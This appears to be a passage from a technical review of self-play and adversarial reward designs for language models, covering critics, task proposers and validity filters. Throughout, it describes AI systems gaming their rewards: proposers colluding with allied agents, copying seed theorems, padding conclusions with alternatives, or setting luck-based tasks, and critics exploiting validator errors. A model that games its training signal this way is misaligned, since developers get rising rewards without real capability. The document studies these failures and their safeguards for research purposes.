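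Agarwal and colleagues then let a controller switch between eight sets of rewards, based on results on held-out problems scored by real tests. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of outputs, partly because the solver abstained more. It tended to abstain on problems it would have got wrong. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference between them may be luck.

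The designers also ran a swap test that paired solvers and auditors from eight points in the controller's run. The designers' measure of value, which penalised undetected errors most heavily, averaged 0.173 for partners from the same round and 0.165 for all pairs. The improvement therefore depended little on the partners adapting to each other.

They also proposed, but did not test, a way to make it risky for the auditor to stay silent. An external judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random fraction ρ of the rest. The system would choose the random sample after the auditor had decided what to flag, and could penalise both solver and auditor for any error found in that sample. If the judge were accurate and the auditor never flagged anything, bad answers would no longer bring a net gain once ρ*D* exceeded Ω. If the judge reviewed 5% of answers and Ω were 0.3, *D* would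 have to exceed 6.

### Paying a critic to find errors

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker no reward for agreeing. A generator writes a text, and a separately trained critic names one claim in it that is probably false. An external validator then checks that claim. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic resembles the discriminator in image generation, but it has to name a specific error that the validator can check.

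The method relies on the fact that a text is fully correct only if its worst claim is correct. R(*x*, *c*) is 1 when text *x* is right about claim *c* and 0 when it is wrong. The generator is trained to maximise the average of R, and the critic is trained to minimise it. A perfect critic would always find an error if there was one, so the validator would need to check only one claim per text.

In the main experiment, the generator wrote short biographies. The validator was FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia. It also rejected accusations about claims that were not in the text, so the critic could not win by making up claims. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with 76,800 validator calls. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 calls.

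Wu and colleagues also froze the critic, and separately replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. These runs used a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

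With the frozen critic, the generator got a slightly higher share of its facts right, but it did so by stating fewer facts. It also learned to avoid the errors that this critic looked for, and the validator soon cleared about 81% of the claims that the critic named. With a trained critic, this figure was only about 60% by round 16. Training the critic therefore kept it useful for longer and preserved more information in the biographies, but didn't improve their precision.

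This critic must always name a claim, so it can't abstain as Agarwal and colleagues' auditor did, and it faces no penalty for checking. It could still stop improving once errors become rare, because its training compares accusations that the validator upheld with ones it rejected for the same text. A text without errors yields no upheld accusations, so there is nothing to compare.

### When the validator is wrong

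Opposing the two rewards makes the outcome depend heavily on the validator. Training with random verdicts left the biographies slightly less accurate than before, but random verdicts contain no pattern for either learner to exploit. Consistent errors could do more harm. If the validator often rejects true claims about obscure people, the critic earns rewards by naming such claims and the generator learns to leave them out. If the validator accepts a certain kind of false claim, the critic learns not to name them, and the generator can keep making them.

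A critic can also increase the effect of a validator's rare mistakes. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently, and a biography contains 25 claims, all true. The chance of at least one wrong rejection is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A critic that learned to recognise these mistakes could therefore beat such a biography about 40% of the time, whereas one that picked claims at random would do so only 2% of the time.

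The biography results can't rule out this kind of exploitation, because FactScore both trained the generator and measured its accuracy. The test biographies were about new people, but any error FactScore made consistently would affect both training and testing.

The programming experiments provide a more independent test because separate benchmarks measured the result. During training, the critic proposed test cases, and the validator judged programs against a solution that could itself be wrong. *RLAC* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls this a simulated solution. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average benchmark score rose from 55.1% to 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for training on a fixed set of tests. The score improved despite the imperfect validator, but by much less than on biographies, where the validator was also the final judge.

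## Task setters that learn to control their own reward

The critic in *RLAC* earns its reward by finding errors in text that another model wrote. A proposer has more control over its reward because it writes the tasks itself.

A solver learns little from tasks that are far too easy or too hard, since GRPO needs some attempts to score better than others. An *automatic curriculum* adjusts the tasks as the solver improves, usually by rewarding the proposer for tasks that the solver sometimes fails. Measuring the solve rate takes little extra compute, since the solver has to attempt the tasks anyway. But the solve rate measures only how hard a task is for the current solver, and a task can be hard without teaching anything useful.

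### PAIRED and the allied agent

A proposer that earns its reward purely from the solver's failures tends to set impossible tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a way around this called PAIRED. Their proposer built mazes by placing a start, a goal and walls, and two agents attempted each maze. The *protagonist* was the agent they wanted to train, and the *antagonist* was an ally of the proposer. The proposer's reward was the *regret*:

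regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is what an agent earns in the maze. An impossible maze gives both agents nothing, so it earns the proposer nothing either. Agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so regret is highest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the proposer has to find harder mazes.

Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved two difficult mazes designed by a person in 40% and 18% of trials. The success rates were 10% and 0% for protagonists trained with a proposer whose reward depended only on their failure, and 0% on both mazes for those trained on random mazes.

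The design relies on the proposer and antagonist benefiting together. Dennis and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible, if the proposer and antagonist could not raise the regret by changing together. An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only that neither could raise it by changing alone. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist can solve only easy mazes, and the proposer sets only easy mazes. The proposer gains nothing from setting a hard maze, because the antagonist would fail it too, and the antagonist gains nothing from learning to solve mazes that never appear. This is the same kind of fixed point as in the strict and lenient example, but here the designers want the pair to escape it. Without the extra condition, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which means little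 if the antagonist is weak.

The proposer and antagonist can also earn reward without helping the protagonist learn. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran PAIRED on a car racing game in which the proposer draws the track. The antagonist took the lead on early tracks, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist kept winning. After 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

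The measured regret in this run was real, since the protagonist drove worse than the antagonist. But the proposer earns its reward from the gap between the two agents, whether or not the gap closes. In theory the protagonist could close it by copying the antagonist, but its own training didn't find that behaviour. The remedies Mediratta and colleagues tried therefore included training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. They also added a bonus for variety, because the proposer tended to settle on a narrow set of designs. With such changes PAIRED matched or beat the best methods of the time, which picked or modified random levels. Older work on coevolution had already described collusion between students and teachers.

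### Rewarding difficulty directly

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the allied agent and rewarded the proposer from the solve rate alone. One language model plays both roles. Each task concerns a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply whichever of the three is missing. Python runs the program to produce the answer key, so the model can't write a wrong one. If *s* is the solve rate over several attempts, the proposer's reward is

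0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

The setter earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. PAIRED excluded impossible tasks by rewarding the antagonist's success. Here, a single success by the solver is enough to show that a task is possible.

The method worked well without any human-written tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. However, the proposer's reward contributed little of the gain. In an ablation on a sister model, training both roles gave 46.8%, and training only the solver gave 45.4%. (The proposer still changed in the second run, because it shared the solver's weights.)

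*CompassPlay* (2026) later reran this method and found a similarly small effect. Adding the difficulty reward raised average coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 48.0% to 47.7%. The figures without the reward come from a single run.

### The solve rate that pays best

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied a similar reward to real software. As proposer, a 32-billion-parameter model takes a working code repository, introduces a bug and weakens the tests that would catch it. As solver, the same model then tries to repair the code. The proposer's reward is −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks. For a valid bug, it is −α if *s* is 0 or 1 and 1 − (1 + α)*s* otherwise, with α set to 0.8. Over training, the model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified,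 a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 percentage points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

Although the formula seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never repairs, the system estimates *s* from only *G* attempts, usually eight, and the solver will often fail all of them on a very hard bug. Wei and colleagues calculate in an appendix which difficulty gives the proposer the highest average reward.

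Let *p* be the true probability that an attempt succeeds, so that *s* averages *p*. The formula 1 − (1 + α)*s* already gives −α when *s* is 1, so the only exception is *s* = 0. There the proposer receives −α where the formula would have given 1, a loss of 1 + α. All *G* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so the expected reward is

R(*p*) = 1 − (1 + α)[*p* + (1 − *p*)^*G*]

Setting the derivative to zero gives *G*(1 − *p*)^(*G* − 1) = 1, and the best solve rate is

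*p*\* = 1 − *G*^(−1/(*G* − 1))

For *G* = 8 this is 0.26, and Wei and colleagues put the preferred rate at around 0.2. The table shows that the peak is broad.

| True solve rate | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Expected reward (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | under 0.1% | −0.08 |

The optimal solve rate *p*\* does not depend on the penalty α. Setting α to zero gives Absolute Zero's reward, so *p*\* is the same for that reward when the number of attempts is the same. It falls to 0.17 with 16 attempts and 0.06 with 64, so a designer who adds attempts to estimate *s* more accurately also pushes the task setter toward harder tasks.

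R(*p*) does not depend on what the task is about, so any task with a solve rate near *p*\* earns the full reward, even if the solver learns nothing from it.

### Two ways to hold the solve rate steady

Wei and colleagues describe two theoretical strategies that a very capable proposer could use to stay at *p*\* indefinitely. They do not report either strategy in their own runs.

One exploit is for the proposer to set tasks whose outcome does not depend on skill. If success is effectively random, with probability *p*\*, the proposer gets its highest expected reward from any solver. Requiring tasks to be deterministic, as Absolute Zero does, is only a partial defence, because a fixed rule can still tie success to an arbitrary detail of the answer. A proposer that writes whole programs has many ways to create such a rule and hide it. The solver can't improve on these tasks, and its rewards don't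 show which attempts were better.

The other strategy uses real tasks of one narrow kind and makes them longer as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues use long multiplication as the example. With invented numbers, suppose that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² small steps, and that the solver gets each step right 99% of the time. It will then solve 12-digit problems about 24% of the time. If training cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, the proposer can move to 37-digit problems and the solve rate will be about 25%, so the proposer's reward barely changes. The solver has become much better at multiplication, but it has practised nothing else. Chaining several moderately hard problems together has the same effect. If the solver gets each of four problems right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole chain about 24% of the time.

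A swap test, which replaces the solver with a much stronger one, could expose a proposer that sets tasks whose outcome doesn't depend on skill, because the stronger solver would do no better than the original. The test probably wouldn't expose a proposer that sets only narrow tasks, such as 37-digit multiplication, because a stronger solver would do better on those, just as it would on a well-chosen curriculum. To detect narrowness, someone has to look at the tasks or measure the solver on something the proposer doesn't control.

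The proposer can use these strategies without the solver's cooperation. Between the two extremes, a lower *s* raises the proposer's reward and lowers the solver's. Opposed rewards like these usually prevent collusion, but the proposer can still keep its reward high without making the solver better at anything its designers care about.

Current proposers may learn too little from solve rates to find such strategies. When Wei and colleagues replaced the reward with +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the trained model did almost as well. They suspect that the proposer learns very little from one noisy number per bug. For example, a bug with a true solve rate of 0.25 commonly gets one to three successes in eight attempts. The small gains from proposer training in Absolute Zero fit this explanation.

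Their proposed safeguards therefore include limiting how much the proposer learns, basing tasks on large and varied real data, and keeping the proposer close to its initial, instruction-following behaviour. The proposer can still learn to write valid bugs and to judge difficulty roughly. In chess or Go, by contrast, more self-play keeps helping, because winning is the goal itself.

### Theorems with too many alternatives

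In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a proposer did learn to exploit the solve rate in longer runs. The paper's method, Self-Guided Self-Play, works in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a mathematical proof. The goal is to prove as many target theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, most of which began as school to undergraduate problems.

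Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter proving model play different roles. In each round the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target that it has never proved, the proposer writes one related but easier theorem, and the solver attempts that too. A third copy, the *Guide*, scores the new theorem. The proposer and solver have separate weights and both learn, while the Guide stays fixed. The proposer's reward is a product:

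reward = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − *s*, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. R_guide combines a relevance score from 0 to 5 with up to two points for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions. If the Guide rates the conclusion as highly complex, the whole score is zero.

To see what the Guide contributed, Bailey and colleagues ran the same system with R_solve as the only reward. After about 4 million model outputs, the proposer began writing far more theorems that the solver could use for training. Their conclusions had also become convoluted, growing on average to nearly ten times the length of a target's. Over 80% were *disjunctive*, meaning that they claimed at least one of several alternatives was true, compared with under 10% of the targets' conclusions. Adding alternatives presumably gave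 the proposer an easy way to adjust difficulty, much as using longer numbers does in multiplication.

The proposer exploited the reward through the theorems it asked the solver to prove. The solver's proofs of these theorems were valid, so the Lean compiler was right to accept them. The solver received more usable training problems than in the run with the Guide, but proved fewer targets throughout training. A developer who tracked only the proposer's reward and the supply of solvable problems would have thought this run was the better one.

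The damage was modest, however. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that runs with the Guide would eventually prove 67.1% of targets, compared with 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The fall in disjunctive conclusions is weaker evidence for the Guide than it looks, because the Guide's scoring rules penalise such conclusions.

### What the proposer and solver each contribute

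In another ablation, the proposer received no unproved target and could write any theorem, with R_solve as its reward. It produced plenty of difficult but solvable theorems, yet the solver proved no more targets than under plain reinforcement learning. In the run without a Guide, the proposer still received the targets, and the results were much better. Tying each task to a target therefore mattered more than the Guide did.

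Bailey and colleagues also froze the proposer, which rules out any learned exploit. The solver soon mastered the kind of theorem the frozen proposer wrote, and the number of useful training problems fell. The final result was better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than training the proposer without a Guide, even though that proposer drifted into convoluted theorems.

The solver can also ruin the proposer's training. In another run, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's attempts quickly became nearly identical, so the solver tended to prove a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The estimated final solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. In the main runs, the solver trained only on correct proofs of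 problems it solved at most half the time, and its attempts stayed varied.

With the Guide and this solver objective, the full system's estimated final solve rate was 7% higher than that of the best plain reinforcement learning run. The solver also overtook a model almost a hundred times its size that had four attempts per theorem. The full system eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the plain run never proved. This comparison favours the full system because it starts from the plain run's failures, and a second plain run would probably have proved some of them too.

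### Could the proposer exploit the Guide?

Because the Guide is frozen, it can't become more lenient during training, as the self-graders in Soft-SVeRL did. The two rewards are multiplied, so a convoluted theorem earns nothing even if its solve rate is ideal. If they were added, a high R_solve could make up for a poor Guide score.

The scoring rules also contain human judgement. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems the proposer wrote, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The Guide therefore works partly because people had already seen those flaws, and it offers less assurance against flaws that didn't appear in the trial.

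A learner can still exploit a frozen judge's existing errors, as in Wang's experiments with mathematics answers. The Guide's rules leave room for this because they give 3 points out of 8 to a theorem that is irrelevant to its target, if the theorem is simple and has no redundant assumptions. A copy of the target also gets 3 points, but copying rarely helps, because the solver hasn't yet proved the target and will probably fail on the copy too.

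The published runs gave the proposer little incentive to exploit this gap. Because of its initial instructions, its theorems scored well with the Guide from the start, and they continued to do so. Training mostly raised R_solve. A longer run, or one that started with poor Guide scores, would be more likely to push the proposer toward theorems that merely look relevant to a 7-billion-parameter judge.

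Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to fall short on the hardest problems because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour theorems whose targets the solver proved soon afterwards. That would tie its scores to verified proofs of the targets, which the proposer can't fake. But it would also make the Guide a third learner, and a theorem that happened to precede a proof would get credit even if the solver had learned nothing from it.

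### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* replaces the proposer's difficulty reward with an estimate of how much training on a task would help the solver with a chosen set of reference problems.

Let *g* be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new task, and let *g*_ref be the gradient on correct solutions to the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the loss on the reference problems by approximately η⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. This product also grows with the length of *g*, so a proposer could raise it by choosing tasks with large gradients. The reward therefore uses only the angle between the two:

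reward = cos(*g*, *g*_ref) = ⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖)

The proposer's reward is 1 if the task would push the solver's weights in the same direction as the reference problems would, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The proposer still earns this reward only if the solver solves the task in some attempts and fails it in others.

In the coding experiment, both roles shared one 7-billion-parameter model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs per method, average accuracy was higher than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 points on mathematics. *CompassPlay* treats mathematics as outside the training domain, because all the tasks were about programs. But the reward was based on mathematics problems, which makes the larger gain there less surprising. The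 new reward also takes more computation. When both methods were stopped at 69 GPU-hours, the advantages shrank to about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets as Self-Guided Self-Play but had no outside reference set. The proposer took a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the *seed*, and wrote a new one based on it. The solver's proof of the seed supplied *g*_ref. The proposer could therefore exploit the reward by copying the seed, because the seed's own gradient is the best match. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were close copies. In an audit at round 39, 77.5% were already identical to their seeds apart from the names.

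To discourage copying, the reward was then multiplied by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the overlap between the symbols in the new theorem and those in the seed. An exact copy therefore earned nothing. The rate of close copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

This version proved as many targets in 93 rounds as the version with the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The final counts were much closer, at 2,031 for this version and 2,010 for the other. Progress had slowed by then, so a small lead in targets meant a large saving in time. Each method had only one run.

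The copying proposer was less harmful than one might expect from its copy rate. Through round 115, it averaged 3.1 more proved targets than the proposer trained on the difficulty reward, and the version with the novelty factor averaged 13.6 more. A proposer rewarded only for novelty averaged 7.9 fewer, so avoiding copies is not enough to make a task useful.

The overlap measure can also miss disguised copies. At round 40, it flagged 1.5% of the theorems written under the corrected reward. The audit, which standardised names before comparing the theorems, found that 4.5% were near-copies, even with a stricter threshold. In the coding experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because it was not shown them.

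## Filtering the tasks in self-play

The Guide and similar rewards are meant to make the proposer write better tasks. A filter can instead discard bad tasks before the solver trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) compared these two remedies by switching each on and off in the same self-play loop, and concluded that the filter matters more.

### The tasks and the filter

The loop builds on Absolute Zero's code and keeps one of its tasks, in which the solver is given a short Python program and an input and predicts the output. Training starts from 32 seed programs and Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and lasts up to 700 steps.

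The filter runs each new program twice, with a limit of ten seconds. A program enters the training pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output both times. This removes programs that crash, never finish or print something random. The filter is a form of decoupling, because it stops the proposer's broken programs from shaping the solver's training. It doesn't give the solver the right answer, and a program can pass even if the solver learns nothing from it.

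Python complicates the experiment because the model had been exposed to a lot of it before training began, some outputs are ambiguous, and the sandbox can be unreliable. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and a conditional. An expression in this language always gives the same whole number for the same input, or an explicit rejection if it divides by zero. The filter admits an expression only if it gives a number at all 25 points where *x* and *y* are whole numbers from −2 to 2.

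### Why a unanimous mistake earns full reward

The solver earns its reward either for matching the executed output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same task. The proposer's reward also has two versions, one that uses executed outputs and one that doesn't.

Agreement rewards can be computed without an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes an early version, which samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. Another version sets each answer's reward to the fraction of sampled answers that are the same. The table shows the average reward under each rule for invented groups of 16 answers.

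| Answers in the group | Execution | Majority vote | Share in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 9 with the same wrong answer, 3 with other answers | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 16 with the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first group, both agreement rules reward the common wrong answer more than the correct one, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 answers make the same mistake, they all get the maximum reward, and the task gives GRPO no further training signal. An execution reward wouldn't correct a unanimous mistake either, since every answer would score 0, but the score would at least reveal the failure.

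*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this happening in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, with majority votes determining the reward. By step 846, the model answered "0" both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning still contained the correct answers, but it earned full reward for "0" because its final answers all agreed.

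Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why unrelated problems can end up with the same answer. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, and *z* is the log-odds of giving the first. Let F(*z*) be the average push that majority voting gives a single problem. Because the problems share the model's weights, *z* changes at a rate proportional to

F(*z*)/N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

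where λ measures how strongly a shared change in the weights moves every answer. The first term moves each problem toward its own majority answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second moves every problem toward the same answer and does not shrink. It starts near zero if different problems favour different answers, but it can amplify a small imbalance while the model is still unsure. With more problems, it has longer to grow before each one settles.

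Ding prevented the collapse in a small Transformer by removing this shared direction, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had already found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that agreement training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. Self-play may be especially prone to this failure because the proposer keeps adding problems.

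### Seven combinations of filter and reward

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations of two solver rewards, two proposer rewards and a filter that is on or off. They ran all four without the filter and three with it. The table groups them by filter and solver reward. Its last column covers 150 of the harder expressions in the invented language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Invented-language accuracy |
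|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Execution or agreement | 0.67–0.71 | about 0.60 |
| Off | Execution | below 0.01 | about 0.53 |
| Off | Agreement | below 0.01 | below 0.53, and as low as 0.18 |

With the filter on, a solver that earned its reward from agreement alone did about as well in Python as one graded by execution. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They compared the weight updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses to mathematics problems. In all five models they tested, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction on average. Wrong votes on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects mostly cancelled out.

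Errors with a common pattern don't cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true one stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 30% this way, it was negative, so training would have moved the model away from the right answers. Broken programs might cause errors of this kind, for example if the solver learned to give them all the same error message. Pu and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it.

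Without the filter, the Python runs could collapse in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement could settle on the same wrong answers, which kept their reward high while their accuracy fell. Solvers graded by execution couldn't earn reward that way, but they had to train on programs that crashed or gave different outputs each time. Those programs have no right answer for execution to identify, so the reward became unreliable.

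The second route isn't possible in the invented language, because its interpreter never gives ambiguous outputs. Pu and colleagues conclude that the interpreter already serves the filter's purpose when the solver's reward comes from execution. Solvers rewarded this way without the filter avoided collapse but didn't improve, whereas those trained with the filter gained about 0.07. That is only about ten of the 150 questions, so the filter's benefit here is uncertain.

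These results limit the main claim that no reward can prevent collapse without the filter. In the invented language, the solver collapsed only when neither the filter nor its own reward used execution.

### When the proposer knows the answer

Two of the unfiltered Python runs rewarded the solver for agreement among its answers. The run in which the proposer's reward used executed outputs collapsed sooner than the run in which the proposer had no access to the truth. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to the truth concentrates on clean tasks, on which the solver converges fastest on a shared wrong answer. On messier tasks, the solver's answers would vary more, so there would be less agreement to reinforce.

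A single pair of runs is weak support for this explanation. Both ended with almost no correct answers, so they differ mainly in how fast they failed, and chance alone can make a large difference in self-play. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) repeated one setting of a similar loop with a different random seed and got 28% correct answers instead of 58% (*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*). In the invented language, the solver that fell furthest, to 0.18, was paired with the proposer *without* access to the truth.

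The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the filter's success. The filter concentrates training on clean tasks too, yet the filtered solver improved under an agreement reward. If clean tasks hasten collapse only when some broken ones remain, that still has to be explained. A safer conclusion is that giving the proposer access to the truth doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on the truth.

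### Letting some invalid programs through

Pu and colleagues next changed the filter to admit each invalid program with probability ε, while still admitting every valid one. Neither role's reward used the outputs from running the programs.

The leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in training, which also depends on what the proposer writes. If a fraction *v* of its programs are valid, the share of admitted programs that are invalid is

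ε(1 − *v*) / [*v* + ε(1 − *v*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the proposed programs are valid. If the filter lets through 5% of the invalid ones, about 5% of the admitted programs are invalid. If it lets through 40%, the share is 29%. But if only a tenth of the proposed programs are valid, letting through even 5% of the invalid ones makes 31% of the admitted programs invalid. A filter with a small leak can therefore admit a large share of invalid programs if the proposer starts writing more broken ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that the admitted programs change what the proposer writes next, creating a feedback loop.

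With no leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy against executed outputs on the training tasks was 0.16. At 5% leakage the gap rose to 0.44, while accuracy on separate Python output-prediction tasks barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those separate tasks was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

A broader validation set, which included easier tasks and tasks of other kinds, hid this almost complete loss of the skill that the loop was training. At 40% leakage, the average score on this set was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 from before training. It fell below its starting level only at 70% leakage.

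*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a noisy grader is less dangerous when the tasks are fixed. Noise mostly slows learning as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Youden's index is the difference between those two acceptance rates, and learning reverses when it is negative. The corresponding index for the leaky filter is 1 − ε, which is still 0.6 at the leak rate where Python accuracy collapsed. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play tolerates less noise. However, the comparison is loose because the grader's index measures mistakes about answers, while the filter's index measures mistakes about tasks. The filter's index doesn't measure how often the agreement reward is wrong.

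Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool that the solver practises on. The main obstacle was finding tasks of suitable difficulty, and leaks of up to 20% in the filter did not increase the share that entered.

### The gap as an early warning

The sweep compares separate runs with different leak rates. It shows that a smaller leak is needed to widen the gap than to damage accuracy. It doesn't establish that the gap widens before accuracy falls within a single run, which developers would need to use the gap as a warning.

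In another experiment, Pu and colleagues trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run through step 400, but fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. In this run, the damage took at least 250 steps to show up in accuracy, which would leave time to act if the gap had widened soon after the leak began.

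This run also makes the 5% leak look less safe. A run with the same leak from the start had reached 0.668, so either the timing of the leak matters or results vary a lot between runs. The large gap at 5% may have been a real sign that this setting sometimes fails.

Some gap between the share of answers matching the majority and accuracy is normal. Wilson and colleagues found that the share exceeded accuracy by 0.09 to 0.10 throughout a run trained on true answers. In a matching run trained on majority votes, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15, and the model ended with lower accuracy on new problems. Growth in the gap is therefore more informative than its size at any one time.

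Part of the jump in the leaky runs may also come from how invalid programs are scored. If such a program has no definite output, any answer to it may count as wrong, even when the solver's answers all agree. If every invalid program had the maximum gap of 1, a third of the training tasks would have to be invalid to raise the average gap from 0.16 to 0.44. By the formula above, about nine in ten of the proposer's programs would then have to be invalid. Measuring the gap only on valid programs would remove this effect.

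The warning also fails when execution supplies the solver's reward, because the reward and the measured accuracy are then the same number and the gap is always zero. The gap would not have revealed the collapse in the unfiltered Python runs whose solvers were graded by execution. Those runs needed a separate test on valid tasks. Measuring the gap also requires an anchor, though a developer who can't check every training task could check a random sample.

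### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

The filter is itself an anchor, because it gets outside information by running the programs. When Pu and colleagues switched it off, they removed outside information about which tasks had definite answers, and in Python this also made the execution reward unreliable. Their experiment therefore partly compares using execution in the filter with using it in the reward, and it doesn't show that filtering works without outside information.

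Filters based on the model's own judgement seem weaker. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that filtering tasks by the model's agreement with itself delayed collapse in an earlier self-training method. Labels in such systems can also deteriorate. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of one self-play system's majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63%. In *AERO* (2026), majority-vote accuracy had dropped to 35% by the fifth round. Both declines may partly reflect harder tasks, but the solver trains on the wrong labels either way.

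He and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether valid tasks are enough to prevent collapse under an agreement reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that people had written, so no proposer could contaminate the data. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps, so their filter may have only delayed a collapse. The two studies used different models and tasks, so only a longer run with the filter could show whether it prevents collapse.

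A poor reward can fail even when the grader has access to the correct answers. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a physics self-play loop that gave partial credit for answers close to the correct ones. On one type of prediction, the average reward was 0.373 over 100 rounds, although no answer was exactly right. The model often just repeated the objects' initial velocities. Pu and colleagues didn't test a reward of this kind, so their finding that the filter works "under every reward variant" applies only to the few variants they tried.

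Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, agree that better rewards alone won't sustain self-play. In their view, it stalls when new tasks no longer contain patterns the model can learn. A validity filter doesn't address that problem, and one of their remedies is to add new material from outside the loop. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites Pu and colleagues for the claim that self-play collapses when *either* the filter or the reward fails. That misstates Pu and colleagues' result, since solvers rewarded for agreement improved when the filter was on.

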